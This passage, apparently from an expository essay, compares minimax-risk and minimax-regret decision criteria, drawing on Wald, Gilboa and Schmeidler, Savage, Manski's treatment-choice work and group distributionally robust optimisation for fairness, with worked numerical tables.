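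Nature's best strategy is the *least favourable* prior, whose probabilities are the shares in the hardest mixture described earlier. Wald proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is also a Bayes solution for this prior. Someone who follows minimax risk therefore acts as if they believed this prior. In the linear example with noise variance 0.5, the prior gives the noisy population a probability of 75 per cent, although nobody has any evidence for that figure.

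Wald conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did, since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice. The ceiling on expected loss doesn't depend on this assumption, because it holds however the population comes about. If Nature were hostile, we would also have a reason to ignore how the rule performs on less harmful populations, because Nature would never choose them.

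Some decision-makers face a hostile opponent. A fraudster who picks which branch of a bank to target gains from the bank's total loss there, including the part that no detection rule could have prevented. The bank therefore has a good reason to minimise its worst total loss. A hospital doesn't have this reason, because its patients don't gain from its losses.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; final version 1989), the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler derive a worst-case criterion from a person's preferences, without assuming an opponent.

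The case for minimising the worst expected loss starts from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. Urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B contains 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability for black in urn B can explain this, because black and red would both need a probability below one half.

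In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people have too little information to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of probabilities and value each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. Suppose a person thinks the chance of black in urn B is between 0.4 and 0.6, and their utility is proportional to money. Either bet on urn B is then worth $40, and either bet on urn A is worth $50.

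In the formal theory, an *act* gives a lottery over outcomes in each state of the world. A *mixture* of two acts uses a random device with known odds to decide, in every state, which act's lottery the person receives. The theory has six axioms:

- **Weak order:** the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- **Certainty-independence:** the person prefers f to g exactly when they prefer a mixture of f with a constant act to the same mixture of g with that act. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state.
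- **Continuity:** if the person prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
- **Monotonicity:** if f does at least as well as g in every state, the person likes f at least as much as g.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** if the person is indifferent between f and g, they like any mixture of the two at least as much as f.
- **Non-degeneracy:** the person is not indifferent between all acts.

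The theorem states that preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that

$$f \succsim g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)] \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(g)].$$

The sixth axiom makes C unique. This criterion is called *maxmin expected utility* because the person maximises a minimum. If utility is minus the loss, the criterion is the same as minimising the largest expected loss over C.

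Uncertainty aversion makes the person cautious. Suppose a fair coin decides whether they bet on black or red from urn B. They now have a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50 to them, while each separate bet is worth only $40. The standard independence axiom of expected utility theory rules out this preference for hedging, because it requires someone who is indifferent between the two bets to be indifferent between them and the mixture too. Certainty-independence is weaker and allows the preference, because it applies only to mixing with a constant act, which cannot hedge anything. An optimist who valued acts by their highest expected utility over C would satisfy all the other axioms but violate uncertainty aversion, because they would value each bet on urn B at $60 and the mixture at only $50.

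Gilboa and Schmeidler connect the theorem to statistics by reading C as the set of possible distributions in Wald's problem. On that reading, their axioms imply Wald's criterion. They mean minimax loss, not Savage's minimax regret. Minimax regret does not fit the theorem because its ranking of two acts can depend on which other acts are available.

The theorem gives only limited support to minimax risk, because it doesn't determine how large C should be. A person whose C contains a single distribution satisfies all six axioms and simply maximises expected utility. A larger set may not lead to Wald's choice either. In the example of the constant and the coin, suppose someone thinks the probability of facing the coin is between 0 and 0.8. The worst expected loss over this set is 0.8 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.240 for the estimate 0.3, and 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.258 for the estimate 0.6. This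 person satisfies the axioms and picks 0.3, as minimax regret does. The estimate 0.6 has the smaller worst expected loss only if C allows the probability of the coin to exceed 0.875. The axioms therefore support caution about uncertain probabilities, but someone who accepts them can still refuse to raise the loss on the constant from 0.04 to 0.25 in order to lower the loss on the coin from 0.29 to 0.26.

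### People bear the total loss

Defenders of minimax risk also argue that the comparison should include noise because it harms people. A patient who receives the wrong dose is harmed just as much if no model could have predicted the right one. If one hospital's patients have an expected loss of 0.26 and another's have 0.04, the first group is worse off, even if its regret is zero.

This premise alone does not justify minimax risk. Someone who minimises average loss also counts the noise, but the noise doesn't affect which rule they choose. For it to affect the choice, a defender of minimax risk must also assume that an extra unit of loss is worse for people who already bear more. Raw loss, unlike regret, then shows who should have priority.

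Many people would give some priority to the worst-off population, but minimax risk makes that priority absolute. It allows any increase in the better-off populations' expected losses in return for any reduction in the worst-off one's, provided that no population's expected loss exceeds the new maximum. In the constant-and-coin example, the constant's expected loss rises by seven units for each unit by which the coin's falls. Someone who gave the coin's loss three times the weight of the constant's would still refuse the trade.

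The argument also assumes that the loss measures harm. Squared error may be a poor measure if only large errors hurt people.

### A threshold where harm begins

The case for absolute priority is stronger when harm begins above a fixed level of loss. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to read scans, and the expected loss is the number of errors per 100 patients. Staff at each hospital can find and correct up to 25 errors per 100 patients, and any further errors reach the patients. The menu has two rules.

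| | Errors, hospital A | Errors, hospital B | Worst expected loss | Worst regret | Uncorrected errors, A | Uncorrected errors, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 5 | 28 | 28 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Rule 2 | 15 | 24 | 24 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax regret picks Rule 1, which lets three errors per 100 patients reach patients at hospital B, while minimax risk picks Rule 2, which lets none through there. Rule 2 prevents only four errors at hospital B and causes ten more at hospital A, but the staff at hospital A correct all ten, whereas three of the four at hospital B would have reached patients. The small reduction in errors at hospital B is therefore not a good objection to Rule 2 in this case.

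More generally, if any available rule keeps expected loss at or below some threshold in every population, the minimax-risk rule does too, and the chooser doesn't need to know the threshold. The minimax-regret rule may exceed the threshold in some populations even when another available rule would not.

The advantage depends on the threshold. If the staff could correct 30 errors, both rules would be safe and Rule 2 would only create more work. If they could correct only 10, Rule 1 would leave 18 uncorrected errors at hospital B, and Rule 2 would leave 14 there and 5 at hospital A. If the hospitals were the same size, Rule 2 would then harm slightly more patients in total. The threshold must also be the same at every hospital. If hospital A could correct 10 errors and hospital B 30, Rule 1 would be safe at both hospitals and Rule 2 would not.

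A chooser who knows the threshold can impose it directly. Wald (1950) thought that limits on part of the risk may be desirable when errors are of completely different kinds, such as when one leads to deaths and the others to financial losses. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) give an algorithm that minimises the overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit. With a limit of 25 in the example, only Rule 2 qualifies. With a limit of 30, both rules qualify, and Rule 1 has the lower average if the hospitals are the same size. Diana and colleagues note that raising the limit slightly can sometimes greatly reduce the overall error. Minimax risk is thus most useful to a chooser who believes that a common threshold exists but does not know what it is.

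### Fairness to the worst-off group

When the populations are groups of people, minimax risk becomes a principle of fairness. Diana and colleagues describe the aim as making the worst-off group as well-off as possible. This resembles the political philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off members of society. Rawls asked which principles people would choose in an "original position", without knowing who they would turn out to be.

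Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, make the comparison precise by treating the groups as players who bargain over one model. If each group's utility is minus its expected loss, group DRO is the Rawlsian solution to the bargaining problem. Minimax regret is the "equal loss" solution, which limits how much any group gives up compared with the model that would suit it best. Group DRO therefore addresses a group's complaint that it is worse off than the others, while minimax regret addresses the complaint that it has sacrificed more than they have.

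Group DRO is only partly Rawlsian, because it averages over the people inside each group, and the worst-off person may belong to a group whose average loss is low. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes this approach as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them, and argues that comparing individuals would be closer to Rawls's original position.

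Diana and colleagues compare minimax risk mainly with the demand that every group have the same error rate. Equality can require a model to make more errors on the easier group without helping the harder one. Their example is predicting which children are at risk at home. Most of the families are disadvantaged, so extra errors for any group make society worse off. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) notes that when noise differs between groups, the only way to equalise their losses is to give some group worse predictions than it could have had. Minimax risk does not require equal losses, and its largest group loss is never higher than the common loss under equality.

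Minimising the worst expected loss can still raise other groups' losses needlessly when the worst group's loss cannot fall. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) addresses this by considering only Pareto optimal models, meaning that no other model lowers one group's loss without raising another's. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks ties by the next-worst group's error. Both refinements avoid increases in loss that benefit no group, but neither resolves the harder case, in which a large increase in one group's loss only slightly reduces the worst-off group's loss.

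In other cases the worst group has much to gain. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A model that classifies by background can do well on average but will fail on birds in unusual places. The table compares standard training, which minimises average loss, with group DRO and a strong penalty on large model weights. The second task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were the smallest group.

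| Test accuracy | Average, standard training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 96.6% | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 93.5% | 41.1% | 86.7% |

The critics' reply is weak here, because the worst group gained 25 to 46 percentage points while average accuracy fell by about one. That group's loss had been high because the model relied on misleading cues, which a better rule could avoid. However, the results compare minimising the worst loss with minimising average loss, not with minimax regret. If a bird is about equally recognisable on land and on water, the best achievable losses are nearly equal and minimax regret would favour a similar model. The results are therefore strong evidence for attending to the worst group, but they don't show that it should be identified by raw loss rather than regret.

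Researchers continue to use raw worst-group loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (November 2026) uses it for patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. It argues that the groups' shares of the training data reflect how often doctors happened to order each combination, and that clinical practice may change. The critics' reply could apply here, since patients with fewer tests can be harder to predict under any model. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) trains models to raise the lowest group accuracy while protecting the privacy of the training data.

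*A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) recommends group DRO where unequal performance could have undesirable consequences, with examples from healthcare, recommendation systems and language processing. Its language example, the 2019 work on topics, is closer to minimax regret because it subtracts an estimate of each topic's entropy. None of these three papers relies on a direct argument that raw loss is better than regret, and they mainly defend worst-group training against average training. In *On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation*, Słowik and Bottou (2022) caution that neither DRO nor careful selection of training data completely solves discrimination.

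### Benchmarks and missing measurements

Minimax risk has the practical advantage of not requiring estimates of the best achievable losses. In the scan example, suppose the service trains a poor model for hospital B and concludes that 28 errors per 100 patients is the best achievable there. Rule 1 then appears to have no regret at hospital B, although its true regret is 4. Under minimax regret, a population that is hard to model can lose protection because the service mistakes the failings of its own model for noise.

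The worst expected loss can also be easier to minimise than the worst regret. Kurtz and van Parys point out that minimising the worst-case loss keeps a convex problem convex, whereas minimising the worst regret can be intractable even when the original problem is linear. This difference matters for large, continuous sets of populations. With a short list of groups and a known benchmark for each, minimax regret only subtracts a constant from each group's loss, so it is no harder to compute.

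Minimax risk still requires good estimates of the expected losses. With ordinary settings, Sagawa and colleagues' networks fitted the training images almost perfectly in every group, so the worst training loss was close to zero and group DRO had almost nothing left to reduce. On the hair-colour task, group DRO and standard training both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1 per cent. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the bird task was 15.4 percentage points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest.

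A high raw loss can also be a sign that a population needs better measurements. The hospital without the antibody test had a noise term of 0.25, which testing would have reduced to 0.09. Its best model has zero regret if the benchmark uses only the existing records, so a service that looked only at regret would miss this problem. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) describes a similar gap in predictions of reoffending, where unrecorded variables such as income or location can make the relation between inputs and outcome differ by race.

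This is a good reason to report raw losses, but a weaker reason to choose a rule by them. The service can see the high loss, buy the test and meanwhile use whichever rule it prefers. Raising the loss at another hospital does not supply the missing measurement. Some high losses are also due to chance. Duchi and colleagues warn that a method which protects any set of cases with high observed losses may protect cases whose outcomes were randomly unusual, so they define subpopulations by their inputs and compare expected losses. This removes the effect of chance in individual outcomes, but a subpopulation with noisier outcomes still has a higher expected loss.

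### When minimising regret gives less protection than a forecast

In March 2026, Kurtz and van Parys criticised minimax regret because it can protect less in the worst case than ignoring uncertainty. Their example is choosing where to put a hub that serves customers, where the loss is a customer's squared distance from the hub. The *nominal* decision is to treat a forecast of customer locations as correct and put the hub at their average. The alternatives allow the true distribution to differ from the forecast by up to a given distance.

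The noise term here is the variance of the customers' locations, and the bias term is the squared distance from the hub to their average location. Minimax regret therefore depends only on the possible averages and puts the hub at their centre. In one instance that Kurtz and van Parys computed, this hub had a higher cost than the nominal hub if the forecast was right, and a higher worst-case cost at every possible size of forecast error.

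An invented example with a hub on a straight road shows how this can happen. In the forecast, the customers' positions have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The customers might instead all be at position 1, or their positions might average −0.2 with a variance of 3.

| Hub position | Loss, forecast correct | Loss, all at 1 | Loss, widely spread | Worst expected loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
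| 0 (nominal) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 (minimax regret) | 1.16 | 0.36 | 3.36 | 3.36 | 0.36 |
| −0.2 (minimax risk) | 1.04 | 1.44 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.44 |

The minimax-regret hub moves towards the customers at position 1, where the loss could be zero, and away from the widely spread customers, whose loss is high anyway. It does worse than the nominal hub both when the forecast is correct and in the worst case. Kurtz and van Parys call this choice optimistic because it gives up protection in bad scenarios to do better in good ones.

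The criticism is correct as a warning to anyone who adopts minimax regret to limit the largest possible loss. It is less persuasive as a general objection, because its standard is the worst expected loss, which is what minimax risk minimises. In the table, the minimax-regret hub's expected loss is 0.64 lower than the nominal hub's when all the customers are at position 1, and 0.16 and 0.32 higher in the other two cases. Someone who thought the three cases equally likely would therefore prefer the minimax-regret hub. Kurtz and van Parys show that the problem can occur, but a single computed instance is not enough to tell how often it does.

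Han and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. They used a 2018 survey to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age. Compared with a baseline that predicted the average income for everyone, using age could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. The minimax-regret model achieved 82 per cent of the possible improvement for non-white workers. For white workers, it did worse than the baseline by 74 per cent of their possible improvement. The two groups' regrets were therefore 18 per cent of the larger possible improvement and 174 per cent of the smaller one, which are about equal in absolute terms. Han and colleagues object to both criteria for treating a unit of loss as equally meaningful in every group, so they do not conclude that raw loss is better.

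Kurtz and van Parys don't recommend minimax risk either, and propose a third method. They object that the ceiling minimax risk guarantees can be too high to be useful. Suppose that the smallest circle around all possible customer locations has a radius of 100, and the true distribution can differ from the forecast by a distance of 1. By their bounds, every hub then has a worst-case cost of at least 50, while some hub has a worst-case regret of at most 1.

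## The case for minimising the worst regret

Defenders of minimax regret argue that minimax risk can make a chooser ignore useful evidence. If one state has the highest expected loss whatever the chooser does, as with the noisiest population earlier, the choice depends on that state alone. According to Giocoli, Savage objected in his 1951 review that someone who minimises the worst loss may sometimes act as if completely ignorant, however many experiments they run.

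### Savage's ladder

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) illustrates the objection with a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder loses 1 unit of utility. Using the old one loses 10 units if it is defective, because the user gets hurt, and gains 1 if it is sound. The ladder's two possible conditions correspond to the populations, and a gain counts as a negative loss.

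| | Loss, ladder defective | Loss, ladder sound | Regret, ladder defective | Regret, ladder sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Use the old ladder | 10 | −1 | 9 | 0 |

Suppose the owner can test the ladder for free, and the test is right 95 per cent of the time whether the ladder is defective or sound. An owner who follows the test has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 if the ladder is defective and −0.90 if it is sound. An owner who buys a new ladder regardless has a loss of 1 in both cases. Under minimax risk, the owner should therefore ignore the test. A more accurate test would not change this, because any chance of using a defective ladder raises the worst expected loss above 1. Savage found this absurd. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, says the crux of the objection is that someone might ignore even extensive information.

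Following the test has a smaller worst regret, however, than always buying a new ladder. Its regrets are 0.45 and 0.10, while those of always buying are 0 and 2. The exact minimax-regret policy also replaces about 15 per cent of the ladders that pass, which lowers the worst regret to 0.38. The severity of the injury is no reason to ignore the test, since the losses already count an injury as ten times as bad as the price of a ladder.

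Another of Savage's examples separates what a player can affect from what they cannot. There are three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. The player must name the type of the odd coin and pays 8 for a wrong answer. The player may look at one coin first for a fee of 1. Whatever the answer, the player also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime.

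Savage shows that the minimax-regret player looks at a random coin and names the other type. This answer is wrong one time in three, so the regret is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67. A minimax-risk player would say "penny" without looking, because the tax makes the penny case the worst one and only this answer keeps the loss there down to 10. If the tax and the bonus were swapped, this player would always say "dime". The tax therefore determines the minimax-risk player's answer even though, like the noise term, it adds the same amount to the loss under every answer.

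The minimax-regret player loses 3.67 more than the other player if the odd coin is a penny and 4.33 less if it is a dime. These differences are similar enough that someone could reasonably prefer either policy, but the tax is a poor reason to prefer one.

Savage's positive argument for minimax regret is that cheap observations can often make the worst regret small. A person whose worst regret is small can answer anyone who recommends another act by pointing out that, whatever the true state, their own act is at most slightly worse than the best one. If one state is bad under every act, observations cannot make the worst expected loss small. Savage limited this defence to problems where the worst regret is small compared with what could be lost by choosing one of the serious alternatives.

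Savage also gave an example in which the rule fails. In 1954, someone is offered an even-money bet that American cars will have stopped using internal combustion engines by 1970. The possible regrets from accepting and refusing are equal, so the minimax regret choice is to toss a coin. Savage thought his readers would consider it a sound investment to bet that the engines would still be in use. Neither criterion takes account of how likely the states are, which is plainly a mistake in this case.

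Giocoli describes another defence from Savage's 1951 review, for groups whose members hold different beliefs. If each member is sure of a different state, the regret in that state is what the member thinks the group has given up. Minimax regret minimises the largest of these sacrifices. Savage later abandoned the approach. By 1961 he was calling the minimax theory of statistics an acknowledged failure, and his 1972 preface lists minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics. His examples are still good objections to minimax risk, but he can't be cited as an authority in favour of minimax regret.

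### A trial that cannot change the decision

The same problem arises when a planner uses a medical trial to choose a treatment. Economists usually state the problem in terms of *welfare*, which the planner wants to be high, and call minimax risk *maximin*. In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), Manski studies how a planner who minimises the worst regret should use data from a randomised experiment. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye credit Manski with showing that a maximin planner would keep the existing treatment regardless of the data.

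Suppose the existing treatment succeeds half the time. A new treatment has an unknown success rate p between 0 and 1, and the planner sees how it worked in a trial. Let a(p) be the probability that the trial leads the planner to adopt the new treatment when its success rate is p. Future patients then have an expected success rate of

$$\tfrac12 + \big(p - \tfrac12\big)\,a(p).$$

If the planner never adopts, a(p) is zero and the expected success rate is 1/2 for every p. If the planner would adopt after some trial result, that result could also occur when p is a little below 1/2. For such a p, a(p) is positive and the expected success rate falls below 1/2. Never adopting therefore has the highest worst-case success rate, however large the trial is.

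The regret is (p − 1/2)(1 − a(p)) when the new treatment is better and (1/2 − p)a(p) when it is worse. The first expression is the loss from failing to adopt a good treatment, which the maximin planner ignores. With no data, the planner's best rule is to toss a coin, and the worst regret is 0.25. With one trial patient, the planner can adopt the treatment if that patient recovers, so a(p) = p. The regret is then largest at p = 0.25 and p = 0.75, where it is 0.0625, a quarter of the worst regret with no data.

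The table shows four policies for a trial with nine patients.

| Policy | Worst expected success rate | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Adopt if all nine succeed | 0.49996 | 0.269 |
| Adopt if at least five succeed | 0.473 | 0.027 |
| Always adopt | 0 | 0.500 |

The third policy is the minimax-regret one. The second, which adopts the new treatment only after nine successes out of nine, shows how extreme maximin can be. It lowers the expected success rate by at most about 4 in 100,000, yet a maximin planner would reject it for that. If the new treatment worked 95 per cent of the time, the same policy would raise the expected success rate by 28 percentage points.

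Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a more general result. In any state where the existing policy is at least as good as the new one, no rule can do better than keeping the existing policy. If the existing policy's lowest welfare occurs in such a state, no rule can have a higher minimum, so keeping the existing policy regardless of the data is a maximin choice. This condition always holds in the trial example, because the existing treatment has the same success rate in every state.

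If both treatments have unknown success rates that could be zero, every policy has a worst expected success rate of zero, so maximin cannot distinguish between policies. *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye, 2009) finds that the minimax-regret policy is often close to choosing the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial, although the two policies can differ considerably in small samples.

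*Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (Stoye, 2007) gives an exact policy for outcomes that are either success or failure. If the trial divides patients equally, the planner chooses the treatment with more successes and tosses a coin if they are tied. If a coin toss decides each patient's treatment, the groups can be unequal. The planner then adds the new treatment's successes to the old one's failures, and subtracts the new one's failures and the old one's successes. Suppose the new treatment succeeded in its only patient and the old one in six out of nine. The total is 1 + 3 − 0 − 6 = −2. Because this is negative, the planner keeps the old treatment, even though the new one had a higher success rate.

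### Can a narrower set of success rates rescue maximin?

Defenders of maximin can reply that the planner has considered success rates that nobody believes. Excluding those rates can change the decision. If earlier research shows that the new treatment works at least 55 per cent of the time, the maximin planner adopts it. But the planner still makes no use of the trial. If the set of possible rates contains a positive rate below 1/2, the planner never adopts the treatment, and if every rate is above 1/2, the planner always does.

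The maximin decision also depends entirely on the lowest rate in the set. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) discusses a planner who knows only a lower and an upper limit for each treatment's average outcome. A maximin planner compares the lower limits, whereas a minimax-regret planner uses both limits. Suppose the old treatment's success rate is 0.5 and the new one's is between 0.45 and 0.95. The maximin planner keeps the old treatment, but would switch if the new one's lower limit were 0.51. The worst regret is 0.45 from keeping the old treatment and 0.05 from switching, so the minimax-regret planner switches. If the minimax-regret planner can divide the patients, 90 per cent of them get the new treatment, and the worst regret falls to 0.045.

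A narrower set of possible states can make a maximin planner use data when the old treatment's success rate is also uncertain. Suppose the old and new treatments succeed at rates of 0.3 and 0.6 in one state, and 0.5 and 0.4 in the other. Each treatment now does worst in the state where the other is better. Without data, the maximin planner divides the patients equally and guarantees a success rate of 0.45. A very accurate trial would raise the guarantee to almost 0.5.

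The planner can also limit the probabilities of the success rates instead of the rates themselves, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) describes this as a hybrid of averaging over states and guarding against the worst one. Suppose the new treatment's success rate is either 0.9 or 0.2, and the planner thinks the probability that it is 0.9 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Adopting the treatment after at least five successes in nine patients gives an average success rate of at least 0.616, compared with 0.5 for never adopting, so a cautious planner of this kind uses the trial. The treatment example is therefore a strong objection to maximin over all possible success rates but a weak one to maximin over a moderate range of probabilities.

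### When minimax regret also ignores data

Minimax regret does not always make good use of evidence either. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, gives an example in which Savage's objection applies to minimax regret but not to minimax risk. Parmigiani also proves that, for problems with two final acts and at least three states, the objection applies to some experiment, whether the table contains losses or regrets. This result does not cover Savage's ladder, which has only two states.

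Stoye's 2007 paper describes a practical case in which a planner learns from a trial how volunteers respond to a treatment, but other people might respond differently. If volunteers represent half of the people who will receive the treatment, the lowest achievable worst regret is 0.25, whether the trial has one patient or a million. If the planner cannot rule out that the volunteers represent nobody else, ignoring the trial and tossing a coin is a minimax-regret policy. Minimax regret then has the same flaw as maximin in the previous example, because it gives too much weight to an extreme possibility.

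Montiel Olea and colleagues find another difficulty when evidence comes from elsewhere. In their example, a government has an estimate of a policy's effect in a similar country and knows only a limit on how much the effects in the two countries can differ. If the limit is more than about 1.25 times the estimate's standard error, no rule of the form "adopt if the estimate is above some cut-off" minimises the worst regret. Infinitely many other rules tie for the smallest worst regret, and they can recommend different actions for the same data. For some data, they also give the policy to only part of the population, which many governments would find hard. However, Montiel Olea and colleagues judge that in realistic decision problems the worry about ignoring data applies more to maximin.

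Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that a person whose uncertainty is represented by a set of probabilities can sometimes do better by ignoring even relevant information, because the information can leave them more uncertain. This is a fair reply to the general claim that more data should always affect a decision, but it does not help much with the ladder, where the owner knows how often the test is wrong.

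### Learning from data of unknown quality

*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) applies minimax regret to a person who does not know how reliable their data are. One of two states is true, each with probability 1/2, and a signal points to the true state with an unknown probability between 1/2 and 1. The person must state a belief after seeing the signal. Regret compares this belief with the belief of someone who sees the same signal and knows how reliable it is.

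Suppose the signal points to the first state, and the person gives that state a probability of a. Under squared error, the regret is (π − a)², where π is the signal's reliability, ranging from 1/2 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The minimax-regret belief is therefore 3/4, with a worst regret of 1/16. Under minimax risk, the belief stays at 1/2, because a useless signal gives an expected loss of 0.25 at that belief and 0.3125 at 3/4. No belief can reduce the loss from a useless signal below 0.25, yet minimising the worst loss makes the person ignore a signal that might be perfect. Che and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing regret.

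Under minimax regret, protection against bad data also slows learning from good data. As the number of signals n grows, the worst-case source's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the worst regret stays above zero even with unlimited data. If the source has a fixed reliability above 1/2, the person eventually learns the truth, but more slowly than someone who knows the reliability. The error falls roughly like e^(−C√n) for some constant C, instead of exponentially in n, so quadrupling the data doubles the exponent instead of quadrupling it. In large samples, the person always draws weaker conclusions than the data justify. This is a disadvantage for someone with good data, although the maximin person would learn nothing.

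### A limit that follows each population's noise

Agarwal and Zhang make a further argument for minimax regret from learning theory, which studies how well a rule fitted to a sample will do on new cases. Their learner has n cases from a training distribution, and each possible population w is a reweighted version of it. The losses lie between 0 and 1, and the number of populations is finite. The learner picks the rule f̂ whose worst regret, as estimated from the sample, is smallest. Theorem 2 of Agarwal and Zhang states that, with high probability, the following holds for every population w:

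$$R_w(\hat f) - R^*_w \;\le\; \min_{f \in F}\,\max_{w'}\,\big[R_{w'}(f) - R^*_{w'}\big] \;+\; \max_{w'}\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{w'}^2\, d}{n}} + \frac{B_{w'}\, d}{n}\right).$$

The left side is the learned rule's regret on population w. The first term on the right is the smallest worst regret that any rule on the menu could achieve with full knowledge of the populations. The second term comes from sampling and shrinks as n grows. B is the largest weight on any case, σ² is an upper bound on the average squared weight, and d measures how flexible the menu is and how many populations there are. The O means the second term is correct up to a constant factor.

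For example, if a hospital supplies 2 per cent of the training cases, each of its cases has a weight of 50, and the average squared weight is also 50. The main part of the sampling term is then √(50d/n), as if the learner had only the n/50 cases that hospital supplied. Because the bound uses the largest sampling term, one small hospital weakens the guarantee for every hospital. Agarwal and Zhang analyse a rescaled version of the method to reduce this problem.

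The proof first shows that the weighted average loss in the sample is close to the true expected loss for every rule and population at once, so the estimated regrets are close to the true ones. The learned rule has the smallest estimated worst regret, so its true worst regret can exceed the best possible value only by the estimation error.

For DRO, the corresponding bound limits the learned rule's loss on every population to the smallest worst-case expected loss plus the same sampling term. Agarwal and Zhang compare the two bounds for Gaussian (bell-curve) populations with the same mean but different variances. Under squared error, the shared mean is the best estimate for all of them, so its worst regret is zero. Writing ε for the sampling term, the bounds are

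$$R_w(\hat f_{\text{regret}}) \le \mathrm{Var}_w + \varepsilon, \qquad R_w(\hat f_{\text{DRO}}) \le \max_{w'} \mathrm{Var}_{w'} + \varepsilon.$$

If two hospitals have variances of 1 and 100, the first bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 + ε at the hospital with variance 1, while the second allows 100 + ε. This gap is between the guarantees, not the rules' actual losses. When the distributions are fully known, both criteria lead to the shared mean, so the two rules have equal losses at each hospital.

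The two rules still differ somewhat in a finite sample. With 1,000 cases from each hospital, the DRO learner will in practice use the noisy hospital's sample mean, because that hospital has the higher loss under any plausible estimate. This estimate has an expected regret of 100/1,000 = 0.1. The minimax-regret learner uses the midpoint of the two sample means, which has an expected regret of about 0.025. At the quiet hospital, the expected loss is 1.1 for the DRO rule and 1.025 for the minimax-regret rule, so the DRO rule does much better there than its bound guarantees.

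### Why regret can be easier to estimate than loss

The sampling term in Theorem 2 shrinks like 1/√n, so the learner needs four times as much data to halve it. Theorem 4 gives a faster rate for squared error when the menu is convex, so that it contains every weighted average of its rules. Let r be the smallest worst regret on the menu. With high probability, the learned rule's regret on every population is at most

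$$r + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{r\,B\,d}{n}} + \frac{B\,d}{n}\right).$$

If r is zero, only the last part remains, and twice as much data is enough to halve it.

The rate improves because regret compares two rules on the same cases. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the best prediction is 0.50 and the learner is considering 0.51. The loss of either prediction varies from 0 to about 0.25 depending on the outcome, but their losses on the same case never differ by more than about 0.01. A run of unusual outcomes raises or lowers both losses together, so most of the effect of chance cancels in the subtraction.

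This argument requires rules with small regret to make predictions close to the best ones. Lemma 5 guarantees this for squared error and a convex menu:

$$E_P\big[(f(x) - f_P(x))^2\big] \;\le\; R_P(f) - R_P(f_P),$$

where f_P is the best rule on the menu for population P. To see why the menu has to be convex, suppose it contains only the predictions 0 and 1 and the average outcome is 0.5. The two predictions have the same expected loss, so both have zero regret, although they are as far apart as possible. Adding all the predictions between them makes 0.5 the best one and gives both extremes a regret of 0.25.

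This cancellation does not always help with worst-case expected loss, because the learner has to compare losses on different populations, and those losses depend on different cases. Proposition 6 gives a problem with two populations in which the DRO learner's worst expected loss exceeds the best possible value by order √(ln n / n), even under the assumptions of Theorem 4.

The linear example with populations A and B shows how such an error arises. When the extra noise v in B is 0.5, the minimax-risk coefficient is (1 + v)/2 = 0.75. If the sample overstates v by 0.04, the learner uses 0.77, and the worst expected loss rises from 0.5625 to about 0.593. The increase is roughly proportional to the error in v, which typically shrinks like 1/√n.

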